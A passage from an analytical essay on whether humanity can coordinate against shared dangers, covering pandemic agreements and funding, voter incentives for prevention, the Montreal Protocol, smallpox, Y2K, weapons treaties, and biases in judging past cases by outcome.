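Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of talks on the main agreement, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations lose the people who understood them from the beginning. In those earlier talks, some countries sent 20 to 25 experts, while an African country might have sent one or two.

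### The health regulations and the American withdrawal

Governments had more success with the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. They adopted amendments in June 2024 that took effect in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one it raised in January 2020. A high risk that a disease will spread widely, overwhelm hospitals and disrupt society is enough to declare one. The amendments also created a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to coordinate funding. But WHO still cannot make governments act on an alarm, so they could again "wait and see", as in February 2020.

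The amendments had a procedural advantage over the treaty because they apply to every member country that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas a treaty applies only to countries that ratify it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest funder. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, but they approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than planned.

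Most other governments have kept working together without the United States. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the American delegate objected to the declaration's references to the health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement, among other things. But supporting a declaration requires little of governments, and an alliance of campaign groups that welcomed this one complained that it "contains few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments".

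### Money for preparedness

The same declaration puts the shortfall in preparedness funding at $15 billion a year. The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, which governments set up at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. By 2025 it had raised a total of about $3 billion, a fifth of one year's shortfall. Its first two rounds of grants provided $885 million for projects in 75 countries.

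Filling the gap would cost little compared with another pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. If a pandemic that costly came once a century, the average loss would be $138 billion a year. Spending another $15 billion a year would then pay for itself if it prevented about a ninth of that loss, without counting the lives saved.

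US preparation has been inconsistent. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but Congress did not approve it. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled awards to Moderna, worth up to $766 million, for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. It then wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, a claim most vaccine scientists dispute. The administration put $500 million into vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, an older technology.

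These cuts matter beyond the United States, because the vaccines it paid for in 2020 helped other countries too. Other funders have replaced only part of what it withdrew. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, offered Moderna about $54 million to keep testing its bird flu vaccine. The EU has agreed to pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep factories ready to make 325 million doses a year in an emergency.

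### The cycle of panic and neglect

Public health experts describe pandemic preparedness as a cycle of panic and neglect. During an outbreak, governments spend heavily because voters can see people dying. When it ends, other problems compete for the money. Specialists leave for other jobs, stocks of masks and medicines expire, and defences are run down by the time the next outbreak begins. Preparedness followed this cycle after SARS in 2003 and again after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

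International aid for health fell especially steeply after COVID-19. It surged during the pandemic and has since fallen to levels last seen in 2009, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, says leaders have little interest in preparing because they face other crises.

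One proposed remedy is to move preparedness spending out of the health budget. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a core part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Drug companies would profit from such spending, but the reasoning is sound. Countries keep paying for armies through long periods of peace, and few people consider that money wasted.

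### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. The best-known evidence comes from American natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether federal spending on disaster relief or preparedness won votes for the president's party. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness included flood protection and training for firefighters. The study covered presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the 3,141 US counties. It compared each county with itself across elections and allowed for national swings, so a county's long-standing loyalty to one party would not distort the result.

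Voters rewarded relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending, so a president could save the country a great deal of money through preparedness without gaining votes. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in all.

Voters may reward disaster relief more than preparedness for several reasons. Relief mostly arrives as payments to particular people, while the benefits of preparedness are shared. Television crews film rescues but rarely film drainage projects. Voters also cannot see the damage that preparedness prevented, and the benefits may come after the president has left office. This delay can explain only part of voters' preference for relief, since nearly half of the estimated savings from preparedness arrived within one election cycle.

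In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short agree that the United States spends too little on prevention but dispute that voters are to blame. They point out that the earlier study measured election results and never asked voters what they wanted. In two national surveys, one with 2,932 adults, they found that a large majority supported more spending on prevention, even at the expense of other programmes, and preferred it to relief. Support was strong before, during and after the height of COVID-19 and extended to public health disasters. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief.

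People give up nothing by voicing support in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They also cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. People similarly underestimate each other's support for climate action.

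The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear who provided it. Politicians would then have little reason to spend on it until someone publicised the work. That would be more hopeful than if voters didn't care about the future, because publicity is easier to change than people's priorities. But living through a disaster may not make people much more supportive of prevention. Bechtel and Mannino, in another study that Gilens and colleagues cite, found that people who had experienced more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparation. All of this evidence comes from the United States, and the $15 estimate may not hold for pandemics because it covers natural disasters such as floods and storms.

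### Rules on risky pathogen research

Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The dispute drew attention to "gain-of-function" research, a loose term for experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. The United States has acted on such research since the pandemic, though slowly. It is now an exception to Nate Soares's claim that governments did nothing about the research, which his argument about AI relies on.

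US officials already had a process for reviewing some gain-of-function experiments before 2020. In early 2023 a government advisory board recommended extending it to more research, and in May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. His order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of studies. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the new policy.

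The United States acted five years after the pandemic began, mainly by withholding funding. A funding ban does little to restrict a private laboratory that takes no federal grants. The order also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal funding, but fully restricting that research would probably require a new law.

International rules have changed even less. The Pandemic Agreement lists laboratory safety as one of ten items that national plans should cover, but leaves the standards to existing rules. No treaty specifically limits this research, although the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans making pathogens for use as weapons.

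### What has improved?

Some improvements made during the pandemic have lasted, including sewage monitoring. Before 2020, few American cities tested sewage for respiratory viruses. Infected people shed the COVID-19 virus in their faeces, so sewage can reveal an outbreak even if nobody gets tested. The United States began a national monitoring system in September 2020, and officials have since used it to look for measles and bird flu. However, the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the system's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

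Governments also reacted faster to later variants. WHO classed Omicron as a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, two days after South Africa reported it. Britain, which had been slow to act against Alpha a year earlier, brought forward its target for offering every adult a booster from the end of January to the end of December. The following August, American regulators authorised vaccines adapted to Omicron without requiring large new trials. That was fast for a vaccine, but the variant had already infected much of the population.

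The best example of a faster response comes from Rwanda, which reported an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024. Marburg is a relative of Ebola and has no approved vaccine, but the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, had an experimental one. Rwandan health workers began receiving it within ten days, faster than a Marburg vaccine had ever reached an outbreak. Of the 66 people known to have caught the disease, 15 died (23%), compared with about half in earlier outbreaks. Good hospital care probably explains most of that difference.

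Most of these improvements needed only one government, or one laboratory and a willing country. Sharing scarce vaccines depends on many governments, and it has not improved. Mpox vaccines reached affected low-income countries almost two years after the outbreak began, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). Regulators had already approved an mpox vaccine in 2019, whereas scientists first had to invent the COVID-19 vaccines.

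The board, which had warned of a pandemic in 2019, concluded in a May 2026 report that the world is "not yet meaningfully safer" from one (quoted in Scientific American). This judgement depends on both how well countries have prepared and how large the danger is. The board accepts that new initiatives have improved some aspects of preparedness, but thinks that political division, environmental damage and growing travel have offset the gains. A government can therefore have learned something from COVID-19 and still face a greater risk than before. The board's mandate ends in 2026, and one of its last recommendations was to create a permanent body to monitor pandemic risk.

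## Which shared dangers has the world handled better?

Governments have handled some shared dangers much better than climate change or COVID-19. The best-known example is the ozone layer, which countries agreed to protect in 1987 and which is now slowly recovering. Optimists also cite the eradication of smallpox, the response to the year 2000 computer problem, and the limits on nuclear and biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons.

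### The threat to the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because after it breaks one up, a later reaction frees it to break up another.

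Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough to form clouds, and that reactions on the cloud particles speed up the destruction. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a hole that nobody had predicted.

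Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it twice. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

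The United States had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or some $65 for every dollar spent, compared with 10 cents in the 20-country climate example. The agency's estimates run to 2165 and are very uncertain, but the estimated benefit would have to be more than 60 times too high for acting alone to cost more than it brought in.

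Industry also had less to lose than coal and oil companies have today. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. It had shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, which would create a market for the substitutes. Because the companies that stood to lose from the treaty were often the same ones that stood to gain, the conflict over who would win and lose was much milder than the one over fossil fuels.

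Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later had to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. The treaty took effect only once countries that used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had joined. Non-members therefore stood to lose most of their market from the beginning, which solved the problem of getting started that Nordhaus's proposed climate club faces.

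Poorer countries faced threats but also received money from the Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to set up in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. That is about $230 million a year, roughly 1/65 of the annual shortfall in pandemic preparedness funding.

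Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its secretariat says that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In Barrett's terms, protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, just as cutting greenhouse gases does. The protocol's success is therefore evidence against the claim that countries always fail at such problems.

### From ozone to climate

Companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits its members to cutting their use of HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades.

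The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) quotes an estimate that the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In July 2026, 25 countries had still not ratified the amendment.

CFCs also warm the climate, so banning them limited warming even though governments acted mainly to protect the ozone layer. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks, reports an estimate that the Montreal Protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. That is about as large as the 0.9°C fall in projected warming since 2015, although the two figures cover different dates. The protocol may therefore be one of the most effective climate agreements so far.

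### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer will take decades to heal because CFCs stay in the air so long. In the 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

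A single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. According to NOAA, the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and could have been about 3.5 million larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

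A gap in the treaty may slow the recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because governments assumed in the 1990s that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6% and found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue, ozone-depleting chemicals over the middle latitudes will fall to their 1980 level in about 2073, seven years later than at the assumed rate. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, scientists had already moved the expected date from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 report, partly because they changed their modelling assumptions.

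Outright cheating has been easier to catch. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after Chinese authorities cracked down. But there are few monitoring stations in the global South, and at the November 2026 meeting governments could not agree on how to add more. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose reported emissions still don't match the amounts measured in the air.

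### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year, and its severe form killed about three in ten of those who caught it. The Soviet Union had proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, and in the 1960s the United States became the other main backer, working closely with its Cold War rival. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led WHO's intensified campaign from 1967, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977.

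The intensified campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million, and foreign donors paid roughly a third. The United States spent about $150 million in 1968 alone on protecting itself from the disease, so rich countries recovered their share quickly once they could stop vaccinating. Even so, they were reluctant to pay. WHO's members approved the campaign's first budget by only two votes, and early donations were small.

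Smallpox was also an unusually easy disease to eradicate. The vaccine needed only one dose and could survive tropical heat. Patients had an obvious rash and no animal carried the virus, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around the patient. Polio lacks some of these advantages, since most infected people have no symptoms, and the campaign against it has gone on since 1988. The smallpox campaign shows that rivals can cooperate when the task is cheap and well defined, but it is weaker evidence that they would cooperate on an expensive one.

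### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Banks could have miscalculated interest, and some people feared that power grids would fail. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong. Because of one missed error, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

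Critics such as the economist John Quiggin think much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had hardly any more trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on old software and could use repairs that suppliers had already developed for others. The comparison suggests that the most cautious countries overspent, but it does not show that doing nothing would have been safe, since the late starters also fixed many of their most important systems.

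Either way, the year 2000 problem is weak evidence about collective action, because a bank that repaired its computers protected its own business first and had little reason to wait for anyone else. It is better evidence that organisations will spend heavily to prevent harm they have never experienced, at least when they know the exact date it will arrive.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without these weapons accept international inspections and promise not to acquire them. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament.

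Pressure from powerful countries mattered at least as much as the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and each had allies that relied on its protection. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Inspection was fairly manageable because making the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants. The treaty still has serious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. The existing nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

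Kennedy's warning is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the limits, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. But Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all took real steps towards one before giving up, so the limits probably prevented some of the spread.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The programme produced smallpox as a weapon, although the country had earlier done much to eradicate the disease. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

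A laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and making these weapons doesn't require huge plants like those that produce material for nuclear bombs. This contrast suggests that governments need a way to check on each other when cheating could bring a military advantage.

### Technologies held back by choice

Some researchers look beyond treaties to technologies that people could have developed but did not. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that seem to have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American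 regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

Grace also argues that coordination rarely needs a world government. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, for example, even though few have any explicit agreement about it. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. Social norms can have a similar effect. Even people who think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones rarely wear them in the street, because doing so would seem strange.

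Grace's list is a set of guesses, and the technologies on it have been restrained to very different degrees. Some countries have banned fracking, but it helped make the United States the world's largest oil producer. Nuclear power still supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. These cases show that societies can slow a profitable technology, which is much easier than stopping it everywhere. The strep A ban shows that restraint can also lead to deaths.

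Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviewed, finds a "surprisingly diverse" record of restraint, even over technologies that seemed strategically promising and almost inevitable at the time. In an essay quoted in *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*, Maas adds that people probably underestimate how often restraint happens, because undeployed technologies are hard to study. This is plausible, but the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether people held back out of caution or lost interest, and Maas acknowledges that historians may misread the causes.

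One objection, which some people attribute to the researcher Anders Sandberg, is that things are easy to ban when nobody much wants them. This fits biological weapons very well. The United States gave them up in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs, while the Soviet Union wanted them and kept them. The objection also fits human cloning, for which there is little demand.

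The world has also limited some dangers that came from things people wanted. Countries used about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the 1980s, but people mainly wanted cold food and cool rooms, and substitutes soon provided both. Several governments wanted nuclear weapons but gave them up under pressure or in return for protection. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, though they were eager to use the technique. The pause was short, so they lost little by it. They resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, and the technique later gave diabetics a new source of insulin.

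The objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but none of these exceptions is a permanent worldwide ban on something very valuable that had no substitute, with no compensation for those who gave it up. A commenter on the post that quotes Maas argues similarly that AI's possible benefits are so large that attempts to slow it significantly are mostly unrealistic.

### What the successes have in common

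The table compares these cases with climate change and COVID-19. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Cost of acting | Substitutes | Key actors | Visibility of harm | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Low | Ready within years | A few countries and companies | High after 1985 | Fairly easy |
| Smallpox | Very low | Not needed | Two superpowers, WHO and affected countries | High | Easy |
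| Year 2000 problem | Moderate | Repaired software | Very many, each acting for itself | Low, but with a known date | Easy for each owner |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Low in money, sometimes high in security | Protection by an ally | Two superpowers and a few dozen capable countries | High after 1945 | Fairly easy |
| Biological weapons (mostly a failure) | Low for nuclear powers | Other weapons | A few military powers | Low | Very hard |
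| Climate change | High | Improving, but incomplete | A few large emitters and many smaller ones | Low for decades | Fairly easy |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Very high | None before vaccines | Nearly every government | High after the first weeks | Hard |

The clearest common feature of the successes is that the most important actors stood to gain from their own efforts. The United States would have gained on balance from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, and each bank gained by fixing its own computers. The superpowers were safer when fewer countries had nuclear weapons. Eradicating smallpox depended more on others, because no country could stop vaccinating until every country had succeeded, but each donor's share of the cost was tiny compared with what it would save.

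The other conditions helped in some cases and were missing in others. The year 2000 problem was handled well even though very many organisations had to act and none could see the harm in advance. Easy checking seems to matter most when someone has a strong motive to cheat. It is not enough by itself, since governments can estimate each other's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel records and have still struggled to coordinate on climate change. Where some countries lacked the money or the motive to take part, others usually paid, protected or pressured them.

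Policy helped create some of these conditions. DuPont resumed work on substitutes for CFCs when limits became likely, and giving up CFCs cost less than many companies had predicted. A danger that at first looks too expensive to tackle may become cheaper to tackle once governments commit to doing so, as happened later with solar power.

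## How much can a few cases reveal about a general ability to coordinate?

In premise (3), pessimists infer a lasting weakness in humanity's ability to coordinate from the poor responses to climate change and COVID-19. Optimists do the same when they infer a lasting strength from the protection of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox. Simple arithmetic shows how little a few cases can settle.

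### Two failures and four successes

Suppose every shared danger has the same unknown chance of getting an adequate response. Someone with no prior view treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), so their average guess is 50%. After n new cases with s successes, their estimate for the next case is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

where a and b are the numbers of successes and failures that their earlier opinion is worth. For a uniform prior, a and b are both 1. If this person counts climate change and COVID-19 as two failures, the estimate falls to (1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 25%.

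Someone whose prior carries as much weight as ten past cases, half of them successes, starts with a = b = 5. The same two failures lower this person's estimate only to 5/12, or about 42%. The evidence could also include four successes, such as the ozone layer, smallpox, the year 2000 problem and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Prior | Start | Two failures only | Four successes only | All six cases |
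|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 25% | 83% | 63% |
| Worth ten cases, evenly split | 50% | 42% | 64% | 56% |

Given the same list of cases, the two people's estimates differ by at most 19 percentage points. Switching from the list of failures to the list of successes changes the first person's estimate by 58 points. The choice of cases therefore accounts for most of the difference in estimates, and people on both sides tend to choose cases whose outcomes they already know.

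In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the formula for the uniform prior and used it to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the count of past sunrises alone would justify. Similarly, knowing why governments failed or succeeded is more useful than counting their failures and successes.

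Relying on a tally also means choosing a reference class, the past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to predict it. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* uses COVID-19 as a guide to how people would react if AI became very powerful gradually enough for institutions to respond. It sets aside the details of AI and predicts a middling outcome. One commenter objected that the middling outcome for AI might be extinction.

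### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have long warned against choosing cases by their outcomes. *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from economic development. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth.

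Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger set it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes retested three well-known studies using cases chosen regardless of outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original.

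Leigh's explanation for failures of prevention, that the costs come long before the benefits, could have the same flaw. It fits climate change and pandemic preparedness well, but it partly fits the successful phase-out of CFCs too, which cost chemical companies money in the 1990s to prevent skin cancers decades later. Lists of successes have the opposite problem. Grace looked for technologies that people had held back, so the list can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is.

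### How should each case count?

The formula treats cases as independent, but real cases often share causes. Many of the same governments handled both climate change and COVID-19, and President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement and the WHO on the same day in January 2025. If the two failures count as one, the person with the uniform prior moves to 33% instead of 25%. The successes overlap too, since the United States was important in at least three of them. If the four successes count as two, the estimate from all six cases is 60%, close to the earlier 63%, but it rests on the equivalent of only three independent cases.

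A response can also partly succeed. The fall in projected warming since 2015 has closed about two fifths of the gap to the 1.5°C goal, so climate change might score 0.4. COVID-19 might score 0.5, because scientists developed vaccines quickly but governments shared them badly. The person with the uniform prior then moves from 50% to 1.9/4, or about 48%, and has learned almost nothing from the two cases.

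The scores are arbitrary, and partial credit makes sense only where a partial response does some good. It does for climate change, because avoiding even a fraction of a degree of warming reduces the harm. In Milinski's climate game, however, a group that collected €110 of the €120 target faced the same risk as a group that collected nothing. Someone who thinks a future danger will have a threshold like that can reasonably give no credit for partial successes.

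A fair score also depends on what decision-makers could have known at the time. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had killed a soldier in New Jersey. No pandemic came, several hundred people developed a rare nerve disorder after vaccination, and many now remember the programme as a fiasco. But officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and had to act before they knew whether one was coming, so the decision may have been reasonable. Good outcomes can mislead too. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly through luck. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

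### Disasters that leave no trace

The preparedness paradox is that when prevention works, people may conclude that the danger was never serious. Governments did a great deal about the ozone hole and acid rain, for example, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh noted that people no longer talk about either and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about.

If people remember failures more readily than successes, they can considerably underestimate how well societies handle dangers. Suppose societies handle six out of ten dangers well, but people remember all four failures and only two of the successes. The success rate will then seem to be two in six, or 33%, instead of 60%.

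Some alarms are false, so anyone who credits preparation whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen will overrate humanity's ability to coordinate. To distinguish false alarms from prevented disasters, researchers can look at places that did less, or measure the danger directly. For ozone, they can measure the chemicals in the air and the damage they do. For the year 2000 problem, it is less clear that preparation prevented a disaster, because some countries started late and still had little trouble.

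Other disasters are missing from the record because nobody would have survived to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate such risks. For example, if 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, and people survived only one such eruption in ten, about 500 planets would have no eruption and another 50 would have one that people survived. Of these 550 inhabited planets, 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. People there who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

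Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation runs in the wrong direction, because it starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will see, whereas real people see a record and must infer the risk. Suppose the record shows 11 periods with one eruption and no extinction. If the risk is 1 in 11 per period, the probability of that record is 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. If the risk is 1 in 2, the probability is 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1, or about 0.05%. The record is therefore about 70 times as probable under the lower risk. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

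Thomas's reply is convincing, at least for dangers whose risk stays constant. Survival is therefore evidence that humanity has not been running very high risks, but the evidence is limited because people have been able to destroy civilisation for only about 80 years. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 0.02%. At 1% a year, it would have been 45%, so survival so far doesn't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming.

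### Sleepwalk bias

People can also misjudge societies when they make forecasts that assume nobody will react to a danger. Schubert (2016) calls this sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. The paper's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run short of resources.

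Schubert suggests two causes. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act to change it. Second, people confuse predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which are what they think will happen unless someone acts. A warning may be less effective than a gloomy prediction, because everyone knows that some action will follow. If the prediction does spur people to act, it becomes less likely to come true.

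*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving two forecasts, one for what happens if nobody responds and one that assumes a response. A commenter on the post pointed out that a single forecast can still be accurate if it allows for its own effect. Suppose the true risk is 60% if forecasters announce a risk of zero, and falls steadily to 20% as the announced risk rises to 100%. A forecast of 43% is correct because announcing it brings the true risk to about 43% (60 − 0.4 × 43 ≈ 43).

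Another commenter gave Schubert four counterexamples. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, but diplomats failed to prevent the war. Hitler's generals did not prevent the invasion of the Soviet Union. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but many lifeboats left partly empty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders trusted the authorities to prevent a recession. Schubert replied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but that others expect this more often than it happens. Cases where observers wrongly expected someone to act do count against his claim, but both sides' lists are too short to show whether that mistake is more common than the opposite one.

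Schubert later added conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- The people who could act cannot clearly see it coming.
- It is visible, but voters have more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free riding gets in the way.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert lists climate change under two exceptions, voters' priorities and free riding, and names advanced AI as a possible example of another, dangers that are hard to see coming. The theory is hard to refute because almost any failure fits at least one exception. But the list is more useful than the general claim, because forecasters can check each danger against it. Schubert suspects that they rarely do this and instead expect about as much sleepwalking in every case.

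Schubert has since written that the debate about AI risk shows some of this bias. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) similarly criticizes stories of AI disaster that assume an "inattentive humanity".

### Is coordination capacity a single trait?

Premise (3) also assumes that coordination capacity is a single trait that a society has more or less of. The closest trait that scholars have measured is state capacity, a single government's ability to carry out its policies. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) estimated it for most countries from 1960 to 2015, using indicators of how well each state raises revenue, controls its territory and runs its administration. These three abilities were closely related, which supports treating state capacity as a single trait.

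However, a state with high capacity may choose not to use it. Hanson and Sigman deliberately left that choice out of their measure, so a government that could restrict coal but prefers not to may still score well. They also cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who wrote of "state capacities" in the plural because a state can be strong in one policy area and weak in another.

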